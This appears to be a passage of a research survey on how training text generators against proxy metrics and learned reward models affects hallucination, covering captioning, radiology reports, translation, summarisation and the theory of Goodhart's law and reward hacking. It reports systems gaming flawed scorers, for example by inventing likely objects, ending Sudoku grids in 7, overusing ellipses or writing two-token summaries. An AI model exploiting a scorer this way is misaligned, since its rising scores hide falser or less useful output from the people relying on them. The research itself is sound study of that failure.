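$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

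A program searches each caption for words that name any of 80 kinds of object, such as a person or a dining table. It counts an object as absent if it appears neither in the human captions nor in the dataset's object labels. One captioner produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture with a woman and a phone but no bench. One of the three objects named is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ for this caption is 1/3.

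Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after CIDEr training:

| Captioner | CIDEr | Captions with an absent object | Absent share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
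| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five captioners. Captions from the three that could focus on different parts of the picture as they wrote became less truthful, while FC's became slightly more truthful and LRCN's hardly changed. TopDown's changed most. On a test set of 5,000 pictures, the number of its captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture would rise from about 420 to about 680.

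Part of this increase may come from how the captioners chose their words. The table's figures use beam search, which tracks several partial captions and returns the most probable finished one. When the CIDEr-trained Att2In simply took the most probable word each time, the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 12.2% to 10.8%. The likelihood-trained captioners all did worse without beam search, so the likelihood-trained Att2In must have been above 10.8% without it. CIDEr training therefore seems to have made Att2In slightly better by this measure when beam search wasn't used.

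Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, repeated the comparison without beam search and still found an increase. CIDEr training raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 10.1% to 11.9% for UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB, and from 9.1% to 9.6% for AoA, a newer captioner. But for AoA, the share of all mentioned objects that were not in the image fell slightly, from 6.2% to 6.1%.

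The effect can be much larger on unfamiliar pictures. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested captioners pretrained on millions of pictures paired with text. On familiar kinds of picture, CIDEr training raised one captioner's share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture from 10.0% to 10.9%. On pictures of things missing from the captioning data of this model, VinVL Base, the share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, while its CIDEr score rose from 83.1 to 87.5. For one of these pictures, which shows a green bin with an orange face on it, the likelihood-trained version wrote "a face painted on it", while the CIDEr-trained version wrote "a picture of a dog on it".

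This fits the claim, since the score went up and the captions became less true but, judging by the examples, stayed fluent. For OFA Large, a stronger captioner, the share fell from 8.9% to 8.1% on familiar pictures but rose from 10.2% to 12.4% on unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that CIDEr training leads captioners to include more detail, which is wrong more often when they don't recognise what is in the picture. However, the researchers mostly used versions published by the models' developers, so the two versions of a captioner may differ in more than the reward.

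### Why a likely object pays

CIDEr scores a caption by comparing it with human captions, without using the image. If a caption mentions a bench and the human captions don't, the score falls by the same amount whether the captioner invented the bench or the annotators left it out. A captioner trained on CIDEr is therefore rewarded for predicting which objects people would mention.

A simplified version of CIDEr shows when the bet pays. Suppose every word has equal weight, the caption has $n$ different words, the human caption has $k$, and they share $m$. The cosine similarity is then $m/\sqrt{nk}$. Adding another word with a probability $p$ of appearing in the human caption changes the expected score to

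$$\frac{m + p}{\sqrt{(n+1)\,k}}$$

which is an improvement if

$$p > m\left(\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}} - 1\right) \approx \frac{m}{2n}$$

For an eight-word caption with four matches, the threshold is about 24%. If people in similar pictures are sitting on a bench 30% of the time, adding "bench" raises the expected score even though it will usually be false. The real metric uses longer n-grams and unequal weights, but a wrong word still lowers the score by only a limited amount. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87, while another captioner's accurate "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54.

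The invented objects fit this account. Rohrbach and colleagues found that an invented "table" often follows the word "sitting" or "top", and an invented "sink" often follows "kitchen". Captioners tended to add laptops to captions for pictures of cats, and almost all of them invented dining tables more often than any other object. These errors come from the training captions, where the same objects keep appearing together. CIDEr training can strengthen them but isn't their source, because likelihood-trained captioners invented tables too.

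In another test, Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from using the names of absent objects. For one picture, the unrestricted version produced "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", although there was no cat. The restricted version produced "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", which was more accurate but had a lower CIDEr score (52.5, compared with 69.7 for the cat caption).

Even so, captions that mentioned no absent objects tended to have higher CIDEr scores, with a correlation of 0.19 for TopDown and 0.26 for FC. This is consistent with training having made captions less accurate. Some pictures are easy to caption, and their captions tend to be true and to score well. Self-critical training compares two captions of the same picture, so it can't benefit from the part of the correlation that comes from some pictures being easier than others.

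### The score or the training method

When a captioner moves from likelihood to CIDEr training, it also trains for longer and starts learning from its own captions. The before-and-after figures therefore reflect all of these changes together. Isolating the effect of CIDEr would require a comparison with captioners that had gone through the same training with a different reward.

Later work comes close to that comparison. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, used reinforcement learning to reward a modern captioner for naming the right objects. This cut object hallucination by up to 41% on the dataset that Rohrbach and colleagues used, and up to 29% on a more complex one. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make captions less true. This is good evidence against blaming it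 for the 2018 results, but not a strict control, because the captioner and the details of the method were different.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a captioner can do well on a reward based on CHAIR alone by mentioning fewer objects. The caption "A scene", for example, names no false objects. Their reward combines the share of named objects that are present with the share of present objects that the caption names.

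*CCCaption* (2026) tracked a captioner's correctness throughout training, which most earlier studies didn't do. When the reward favoured detail and didn't check correctness, it kept rising, but correctness dropped markedly in the later stages. This is direct evidence that over-optimisation can produce false descriptions, although the reward was for detail rather than CIDEr. A single comparison early in training could therefore miss the drop in correctness.

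The information a captioner receives about the picture also affects how often it mentions absent objects. Biten and colleagues gave UpDown a list of objects found by a separate detector, and its share of captions with an absent object fell from 10.1% to 6.4% before any CIDEr training. CIDEr training then lowered it to 5.9%. For AoA with the same kind of list, CIDEr training raised the share from 7.1% to 7.8%. The list thus had a larger effect than CIDEr training in either direction, and for UpDown it eliminated the harm from CIDEr training.

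### Radiology summaries became more accurate

Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their X-ray summariser, because they trained the same starting model with the same method and changed only the reward. One version used a ROUGE-L reward, another a factual reward, and the third both. All three kept the likelihood loss.

For the factual reward, a program read the generated summary and marked whether it reported each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The reward was the share of these marks that matched the marks for the radiologist's summary. Zhang and colleagues then tested each version with a factual F1 score, which they calculated for each finding across the test set and averaged:

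$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of summaries that correctly report a finding, $FP$ the number that report it falsely, and $FN$ the number that leave it out. The test doesn't use simple accuracy because a summariser that never reported a rare disease would be right almost every time.

| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
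|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The ROUGE reward achieved 73% of the factual reward's improvement in F1 at the Stanford hospital and 66% at the Rhode Island one. This is strong evidence that an overlap reward can improve accuracy. Adding ROUGE to the factual reward lowered F1 slightly at both hospitals, so the two rewards don't rank summaries identically, but any conflict between them was small.

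Part of the contrast with captioning may arise because F1 penalises omissions as much as false reports, while CHAIR ignores omissions. Suppose 100 patients have a finding, and a cautious summariser reports it correctly for 40 of them and falsely for 10 others. Its F1 is $80/150$, or 53%. After training, it reports the finding correctly for 60 patients and falsely for 20. F1 rises to $120/180$, or 67%, although false reports have doubled and their share of all reports has risen from 20% to 25%. The actual summariser had many omissions to fix because it started with a habit of writing "no significant interval change". Its rise in F1 therefore doesn't show that it made fewer false statements.

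Two radiologists compared 50 Stanford summaries by the likelihood-only version with those by the version trained on both rewards. On correctness and completeness together, they judged the version with both rewards better in 31% of comparisons and worse in 14%. On fluency, they judged it better in 7% and worse in 33%. They didn't rate the version trained with ROUGE alone, so the only evidence of its accuracy comes from automatic evaluation.

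The optimisation for ROUGE was also fairly mild. Training stopped when the summariser reached its best score on held-out data, and the likelihood loss kept its output close to ordinary radiology prose. The experiment shows the effect of moderate ROUGE training, and *CCCaption*'s curves are a reason not to assume that much more would have kept helping.

Radiology researchers still use overlap rewards. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, trained a system that writes reports directly from X-rays, with ordinary BLEU (BLEU-4) as the reward. They chose it because it varies little and tends to rise and fall with clinical accuracy. Their system set a record clinical F1 of 0.506, 4.5% above earlier leading methods. But they regularly returned the system to its best saved version, which they chose partly by a separate measure of factual consistency. This gave BLEU's errors less chance to build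 up, so the result doesn't isolate BLEU's effect.

*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compared a clinical reward with combinations of clinical and BLEU rewards. The clinical reward alone gave a clinical F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Mixing in BLEU from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 but lowered F1 to 0.510. Adding BLEU only in a second phase raised both, BLEU-4 to 0.097 and F1 to 0.516. The paper describes the first mixture as forcing a sacrifice of accuracy for style, which seems too strong for a difference of 0.004 in F1. The second-phase result suggests that a BLEU reward need not reduce accuracy if the system has already learned to get the findings right.

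### Fewer hallucinated translations

In translation, the best evidence on overlap rewards also goes against the claim. Wang and Sennrich (*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, 2020) trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on law, computing, film subtitles and the Koran. They used likelihood training first, then minimum risk training with a form of BLEU adapted to single sentences as the reward.

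Two native German speakers judged 500 of each system's translations of this unfamiliar text. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the source. Minimum risk training lowered the share of hallucinations from 35% to 29% for one system and from 33% to 26% for another that had used label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too certain during likelihood training. BLEU rose from 9.7 to 10.2 for the first system and from 11.2 to 12.0 for the second. On medical text, BLEU hardly changed, and only 1% to 2% of the likelihood-trained systems' translations were hallucinations, so there was little left to improve.

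The study attributes the improvement to reduced exposure bias. A translation system trained only on correct preceding words can come to rely too much on them and too little on the source. One German sentence meant roughly "So don't listen to the deniers", but the likelihood-trained system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning in a medicine leaflet. Once the system has written "Do not", the rest of the warning is a very natural continuation.

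To test this explanation, Wang and Sennrich measured how much probability the translator gave each word of a correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The likelihood-trained system gave the correct translation clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a bad start was unlikely to count against a sentence later on. The gap between correct and random sentences widened with minimum risk training, in which the system writes its own translations and learns from their scores.

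Minimum risk training also reduced the increase in hallucinations caused by beam search. With likelihood training and label smoothing, the share of hallucinations grew from 27% without beam search to 39% when the search kept 50 partial translations. After minimum risk training, it grew from 24% to 32%. A wider search is more likely to keep a bad beginning whose later words look very probable.

Some former hallucinations became better translations, such as "We have found it" in place of "Do not pass it", but others only became less fluent. The new translation of the sentence about deniers was "Do not apply to dleugner". This is still wrong, but it no longer counts as a hallucination because it isn't fluent, and readers are less likely to be misled by it.

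The study's narrow definition of hallucination is another limit, because it leaves out small errors such as a missing "not", which BLEU penalises least. The study also changes the reward and the source of the training text together, so its results don't show whether BLEU helped or whether the system would have gained from any training on its own translations. Choshen's experiment with a constant reward shows why it matters to separate the two. Wang and Sennrich do establish that optimising BLEU didn't increase translations completely detached from the source in their experiments, and that likelihood training produced many of them without optimising a metric.

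### References that teach a generator to guess

Likelihood-trained generators can also learn from their training data to write unsupported text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 BBC articles. Each article's "summary" is its introductory sentence, in which journalists often include facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention, such as a first name or a year.

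Three annotators checked summaries of 500 articles by four systems, along with the journalists' own. By their count, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences contained something the article didn't support. The systems' figures were much the same, from 73.1% to 79.3%. The journalists' additions were presumably true because they knew the story. The systems had learned to add similar details without knowing them, and over 90% of their additions from outside the article were wrong. (This is far worse than the finding Li and colleagues cite, in which most unsupported names were factual, but that research judged single names while Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries.)

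One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In one system's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor. The summary got the party, first name and result wrong, yet its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, well above that system's average of 30.0.

All four systems used likelihood training, so a ROUGE reward can't have caused these errors. But a ROUGE reward would also encourage guessing when references contain details missing from the article. If the journalist's sentence includes a year that the article lacks, a summariser raises its ROUGE score by guessing the year correctly and loses little by guessing wrong. Poor references and metric training could therefore make each other's effects worse, though Maynez and colleagues didn't test this.

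Maynez and colleagues tested how well ROUGE tracks faithfulness. Its rank correlation with the annotators' judgments was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. A classifier that estimates whether the article implies the summary reached 0.43. When they used this classifier to choose among four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Choosing by ROUGE instead would therefore sometimes pass over the more faithful summary.

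One system nevertheless had both the highest ROUGE score and the most faithful summaries. It started from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, so a better model can improve both at once.

*FEQA* (2020) found that summarisers trained on XSum were much less faithful than those trained on the CNN and Daily Mail articles that Paulus and colleagues had used. Two of the XSum systems made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. XSum's reference sentences are probably part of the reason. But summarisers trained on CNN and Daily Mail mostly copy from the article, which makes it easy to stay faithful, so the comparison mixes the effects of bad references and more rewriting.

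### Mismatched translations

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a more controlled test of bad training data. They took 160,000 correct German-English sentence pairs and added 21,000 pairs whose translations had nothing to do with the source. They trained a separate translation model on each pattern of mismatches, then checked its translations of 21 German sentences by hand.

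| Mismatched pairs added | BLEU on the normal test | Hallucinations in 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0 |
| Different sources, different translations | 33.75 | 7 |
| Different sources, the same few translations | 33.26 | 9 |
| The same 21 sources, different translations | 34.03 | 16 |

The kind of mismatch determined the kind of hallucination. When the same few translations recurred, the translator often copied one of them word for word. It rendered a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When the same sources recurred with different translations, the output tended to loop. One translation began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and ended by repeating "has been in the past". The 21 test sentences in this last case had themselves been paired with wrong translations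 in training, which makes 16 failures less surprising.

This experiment isolates the effect of the data, since the architecture and training settings stayed the same. BLEU wasn't the reward, but a developer using it to choose a translator would have picked the one with the most hallucinations, because it had the highest score. In the opposite direction, from English to German, the translator with the same kind of mismatches also had the highest BLEU. The differences in score are small enough to be chance, but the hallucinations didn't lower the score.

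Such errors can also spread from one system to another, because developers often train a new translator on the output of an existing one. Raunak and colleagues ran an automatic hallucination detector on the original training data and on data made this way. It flagged 41 translations in the original data, 120 in data from a translator trained without added mismatches, and 688 in data from the translator that had learned the same few wrong translations.

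### BLEU as a reward for modern models

If poor references are a large part of the problem, an overlap reward should work better with good ones. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BLEUBERI* on general requests, for which developers had long considered BLEU unsuitable. They trained modern language models on 5,000 requests, rewarding them for overlap with a good reference answer. About half of the references in the pool they drew on came from people and half from other language models.

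They also trained the same models on the same requests in other ways, including likelihood training and reinforcement learning with a reward model. They then used an automatic check to count the supported factual claims in long answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The BLEU-trained version scored higher than both alternatives on two of three sets of questions, and about the same as the reward-model version on the third. The two reinforcement learning versions differed only in their reward, so this is good evidence that BLEU can be at least as safe for factual accuracy as a learned score. As with the radiology F1, a model can raise its score on this check by making more true claims as well as by avoiding false ones.

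As a further control, training with a random reward raised the model's average on four general benchmarks only from 34.3 to 35.3, while the BLEU reward raised it to 44.6 and the reward model to 45.9. This model learned something from BLEU itself, unlike the translator in Choshen's experiment.

Overlap can reflect factual accuracy when the reference is correct and specific. One request was for the world's population in 2000. The reference contained "6.1 billion", and the answer with the right figure scored 0.18 in BLEU, while one with wrong figures scored 0.10. Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms than earlier researchers had. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

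BLEU matched people's choices between two answers 74.2% of the time when it used five references from various models, but only 60.9% of the time with a single reference from a very small model, which was worse than always choosing the longer answer.

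## Why optimisation finds the errors in a score

Training on overlap metrics made some systems less truthful and others more truthful. Since 2018, researchers have developed a general account of when raising a proxy score also raises quality. The account covers both scores computed by counting words and scores from neural networks that predict human ratings.

### A flaw in one output out of a hundred

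Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs share a flaw, such as an invented quotation, and the scorer wrongly ranks every flawed output above every sound one. Best-of-N returns a flawed output unless all $N$ candidates are sound, so the chance of a flawed result is

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

If a scorer misjudges about one output in a hundred, the chance that it misjudges at least one of $N$ independently sampled outputs is 10% for $N = 10$, 63% for $N = 100$ and 99% for $N = 500$.

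The opposite mistake, underrating good text, does almost no harm. If the scorer wrongly ranked 1% of good outputs last, best-of-10 would return one of them only if the scorer had made this mistake on all ten candidates, which has a probability of $0.01^{10}$. Optimisation therefore favours text that the scorer overrates, although a scorer's accuracy figure counts overrating and underrating equally.

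Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the fact that the best generator under the penalised objective is an "exponential tilting" of the starting one:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If flawed outputs all score 1 point more than sound ones, their share becomes

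$$\frac{0.01\, e^{1/\beta}}{0.01\, e^{1/\beta} + 0.99}$$

which is 7% for $\beta = 0.5$, 60% for $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% for $\beta = 0.1$. The change is abrupt because writing only flawed outputs would raise the average score by 0.99 and incur a penalty of $\beta \ln 100$, or $4.6\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty far outweighs the gain, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is less than half of it.

In principle, training can amplify much rarer flaws than best-of-N can. A flaw that affects 1% of outputs makes up half of the results with 69 candidates or a $\beta$ of 0.22. For a flaw that affects one output in a million to make up half, best-of-N needs about 693,000 candidates, but $\beta$ only has to fall to 0.07. In practice, a generator may never sample such a rare flaw during training, the same limit that Choshen and colleagues found in translation.

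These formulas don't require the flaw to be a falsehood, but the tilt quantifies how far the penalty favours fluent errors over gibberish. If the scorer overrates well-written inventions and gibberish by the same amount, their relative frequency stays the same at every $\beta$. Inventions that make up 1% of the starting generator's outputs would therefore remain 10,000 times as common as gibberish that makes up one in a million.

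### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Real scorers go wrong in more varied ways than this. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. The score $M$ equals the quality $G$ plus a random error, so choosing a high score also means choosing a lucky error. A summary may win partly because it happens to use the same synonyms as the reference. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero and variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the expected quality of an output that scores $m$ is

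$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2}\; m$$

When quality and random error have equal variances, error accounts for half of a high score on average. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 10 outputs has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09, while the highest-scoring of 500 averages 4.29 and 2.15. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric can avoid this effect. It inflates scores, but quality still rises with more outputs to choose from, so ordinary noise can't explain text that gets worse.

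Extremal Goodhart can explain why optimisation finds the errors in a score. Optimisation pushes the text outside the range in which people checked the score, where the score may fail. It may have been too simple a rule from the start. For instance, longer answers may be better between 50 and 200 words, but a scorer that has learned "longer is better" will also give a higher score to an answer of 5,000 words. Alternatively, the relationship between the score and quality may change outside the checked range. A measure of faithfulness may work on full sentences but mean nothing for a two-word summary.

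Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Of the four forms, this leads most directly to fluent false text. People who know a subject tend to give exact dates and figures, so raters may learn to trust answers that contain them. A generator that adds made-up dates then raises its score while making more false statements.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party whose aims differ from those of the people using the metric. If buyers compare translation systems by one metric, a vendor can train its system on that metric, and buyers will tend to choose the vendor that trained on it most aggressively. The four forms often occur together. For example, the vendor's training may well succeed by exploiting an extremal or causal weakness.

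### Errors that can be very large

The size of a scorer's errors matters as well as their number. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score $U$ as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, and ask how likely extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance $\bar F(t)$ of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\, \bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

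A power law such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy tails. If the starting generator's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some generator has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the start below $\varepsilon$. To construct it, they take all outputs that score above a very high threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. This adds about $c$ or more to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly

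$$\frac{c}{t}\, \ln \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With the power law above, $c = 10$ and $t$ at one million, about one in 100,000 of the new generator's outputs is overrated. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The method fails with a normal distribution because the logarithm grows so fast that the divergence increases with $t$.

If quality itself is light-tailed, the average quality of such generators ends up no higher than the starting generator's as their divergence from it approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although nearly all of the text is the same as before. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal determines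 which one applies. In their terms, Kwa's generator is an example of the weak law. Kwa and colleagues prove only that this generator exists, and they think ordinary penalised training is more likely to end somewhere else.

Light-tailed errors can allow unlimited improvement. Suppose quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, quality has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously. Then the average quality of the optimal generator grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. The tilt shows why, because it splits into two factors:

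$$e^{(V + X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

If error and quality are independent, the first factor changes quality just as a perfect scorer would.

Kwa and colleagues prove matching results for a system that keeps any output scoring above a threshold $t$, again with independent quality and error. Average quality returns to its starting level as $t$ rises if three conditions hold:

- Quality has a finite average.
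- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is extreme, one huge error is almost always responsible.
- Quality has a much lighter tail than the error, so that $t^p\, \bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$.

Quality instead grows without limit if it has a finite average and no upper bound, and if the error's tail is so light that $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero.

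To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no useful exploit. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

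Such reward models would be safe to optimise if their errors were also independent of quality. But in experiments with other reward models, quality fell under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality aren't independent. In their example, the scorer rates very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes random errors on middling ones. These errors average zero and have light tails, but nearly everything scoring above a high enough threshold is still middling text that the scorer has overrated, so quality stops improving.

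### Whether any imperfect score is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question: can optimising an imperfect score ever be certain not to reduce quality? Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average proxy score and average quality of a generator $\pi$. The two scores are hackable on a set of possible generators if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

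$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers quality.

Their main theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, which includes a generator with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit. The set of generators must contain an open set, which roughly means that some generator in it stays in the set when its probabilities shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, two non-constant scores are unhackable only if they rank all the generators identically. Any other proxy is hackable unless it gives every generator the same score.

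A scorer can be hackable even if it ranks every individual answer correctly. Suppose a false answer has a quality of 0, a short true answer 1 and a detailed true answer 2, and the scorer gives them 0, 1 and 10. A generator that always writes short true answers averages 1 in both quality and score. A generator that always attempts detailed answers and gets 40% of them right averages 0.8 in quality but 4 in score. Training that shifted a generator from the first behaviour to the second would quadruple its score while making 60% of its answers false. The scorer's only error is that it overvalues detailed true answers, which raises the average score enough to outweigh the false ones.

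Skalse and colleagues show that considering only generators with nearly the best proxy score, or only those that almost always make the same choice, still doesn't guarantee a useful unhackable proxy. For a finite list of generators, they argued that one always exists if at least two of the generators behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the generators' visit counts, which record how often each one takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-constant score can only rank the generators in one order or its reverse.

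A developer who uses a score to choose among a few finished models is choosing from a finite list. A safe proxy exists for such a list, but a carelessly chosen one can still fail. In one of Skalse's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone would rank a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

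Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A score is hackable if it ranks a single pair of generators in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other. They also say that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked, and that people had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues give a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with quality for the starting generator is hackable if fully optimising it leaves quality lower than at the start. This is much closer to what an experiment on false text needs to measure.

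### Three sources of error in learned scorers

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three sources of error in scorers trained on human ratings. People may mislabel some examples, a feature unrelated to quality may happen to occur alongside good ratings, or the data may leave out some kinds of text.

They tested each source with Sudoku, because a program can check every answer. A generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid 9-by-9 grid and had to write the rest. A second network learned from labelled grids to estimate the probability that a grid was valid, and the generator trained on this estimate by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. They chose the $\beta$ that gave the highest score.

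To test the effect of mislabelling, Pang and colleagues trained the scorer on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. The valid half included 500 grids that were actually invalid, or 0.05% of the data. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The scorer was right about 99.3% of held-out examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried.

A generator trained by likelihood alone completed 74.7% of grids correctly, even though its training data included the bad examples. With reinforcement learning, the average score rose above 0.8, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15%. About 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference answers. By the tilt formula, a score advantage of only about $8.6\beta$ is enough to raise a pattern's frequency from 0.1% to 85%.

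The second test used correctly labelled data with a misleading pattern. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, a number appeared twice among the last nine. Such a repeat makes a grid invalid, but a grid without one can still be invalid for other reasons. The scorer still achieved 99.9% accuracy on held-out data. During the first 1,500 training steps, the generator mostly avoided these repeats, but 92.8% of its outputs without them were wrong. These wrong grids scored an average of 0.983, against 0.999 for correct ones, so solving the whole puzzle added only 0.016 to what the generator could get by avoiding repeats.

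For the third test, every grid in the scorer's data ended in 1. The scorer wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1 and 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another number.

| Source of error | Scorer accuracy on held-out data | Average score in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled examples | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Misleading pattern | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
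| Missing kinds of grid | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

The held-out accuracies are so high because the held-out grids come from the same source as the training grids. During reinforcement learning, the generator writes its own grids, and soon most of them are of a kind that was rare or absent in the scorer's training data. Wang and colleagues generalise this as the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A single number can't preserve everything people care about, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis is hard to test, but it describes the Sudoku results well, since ending a grid in 7 is much easier than solving it.

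### What happened with real text

Pang and colleagues also trained systems on real language. For Chinese-to-English translation, their scorer learned from professional translators' annotations to predict whether each word belonged to an error-free passage. The translators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, presumably because an ellipsis is rarely a mistranslation. As the translation system trained against this scorer, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the likelihood-trained system. The KL penalty had a $\beta$ of 0.1, a hundred times the value in one well-known chatbot project of the time.

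In another training run, the translation system began to overuse the word "conduct". The word made up only 0.01% of the annotated data, where about 95% of its uses were free of errors. Given a source sentence about 66 countries and regions that had reported mosquito-borne transmission of the Zika virus since 2015, the system wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In a third run, it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such phrases would only lead the system to overuse others that are harder to notice.

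One summariser had to write a summary that was faithful to every article in a group. Its reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate and had been trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer. The reward didn't require summaries to be useful, and a summary that short contains almost nothing that could be false, so the classifier may even have been right to accept it.

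The last experiment used BLEURT, a learned metric, as the reward for German-to-English translation. The BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became increasingly repetitive. Among these long translations, those in which over 40% of three-word sequences were repeats scored an average of 42.7, and those with under 20% scored 42.3. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were as repetitive as the first group. Repetition remained a problem even with a large KL penalty.

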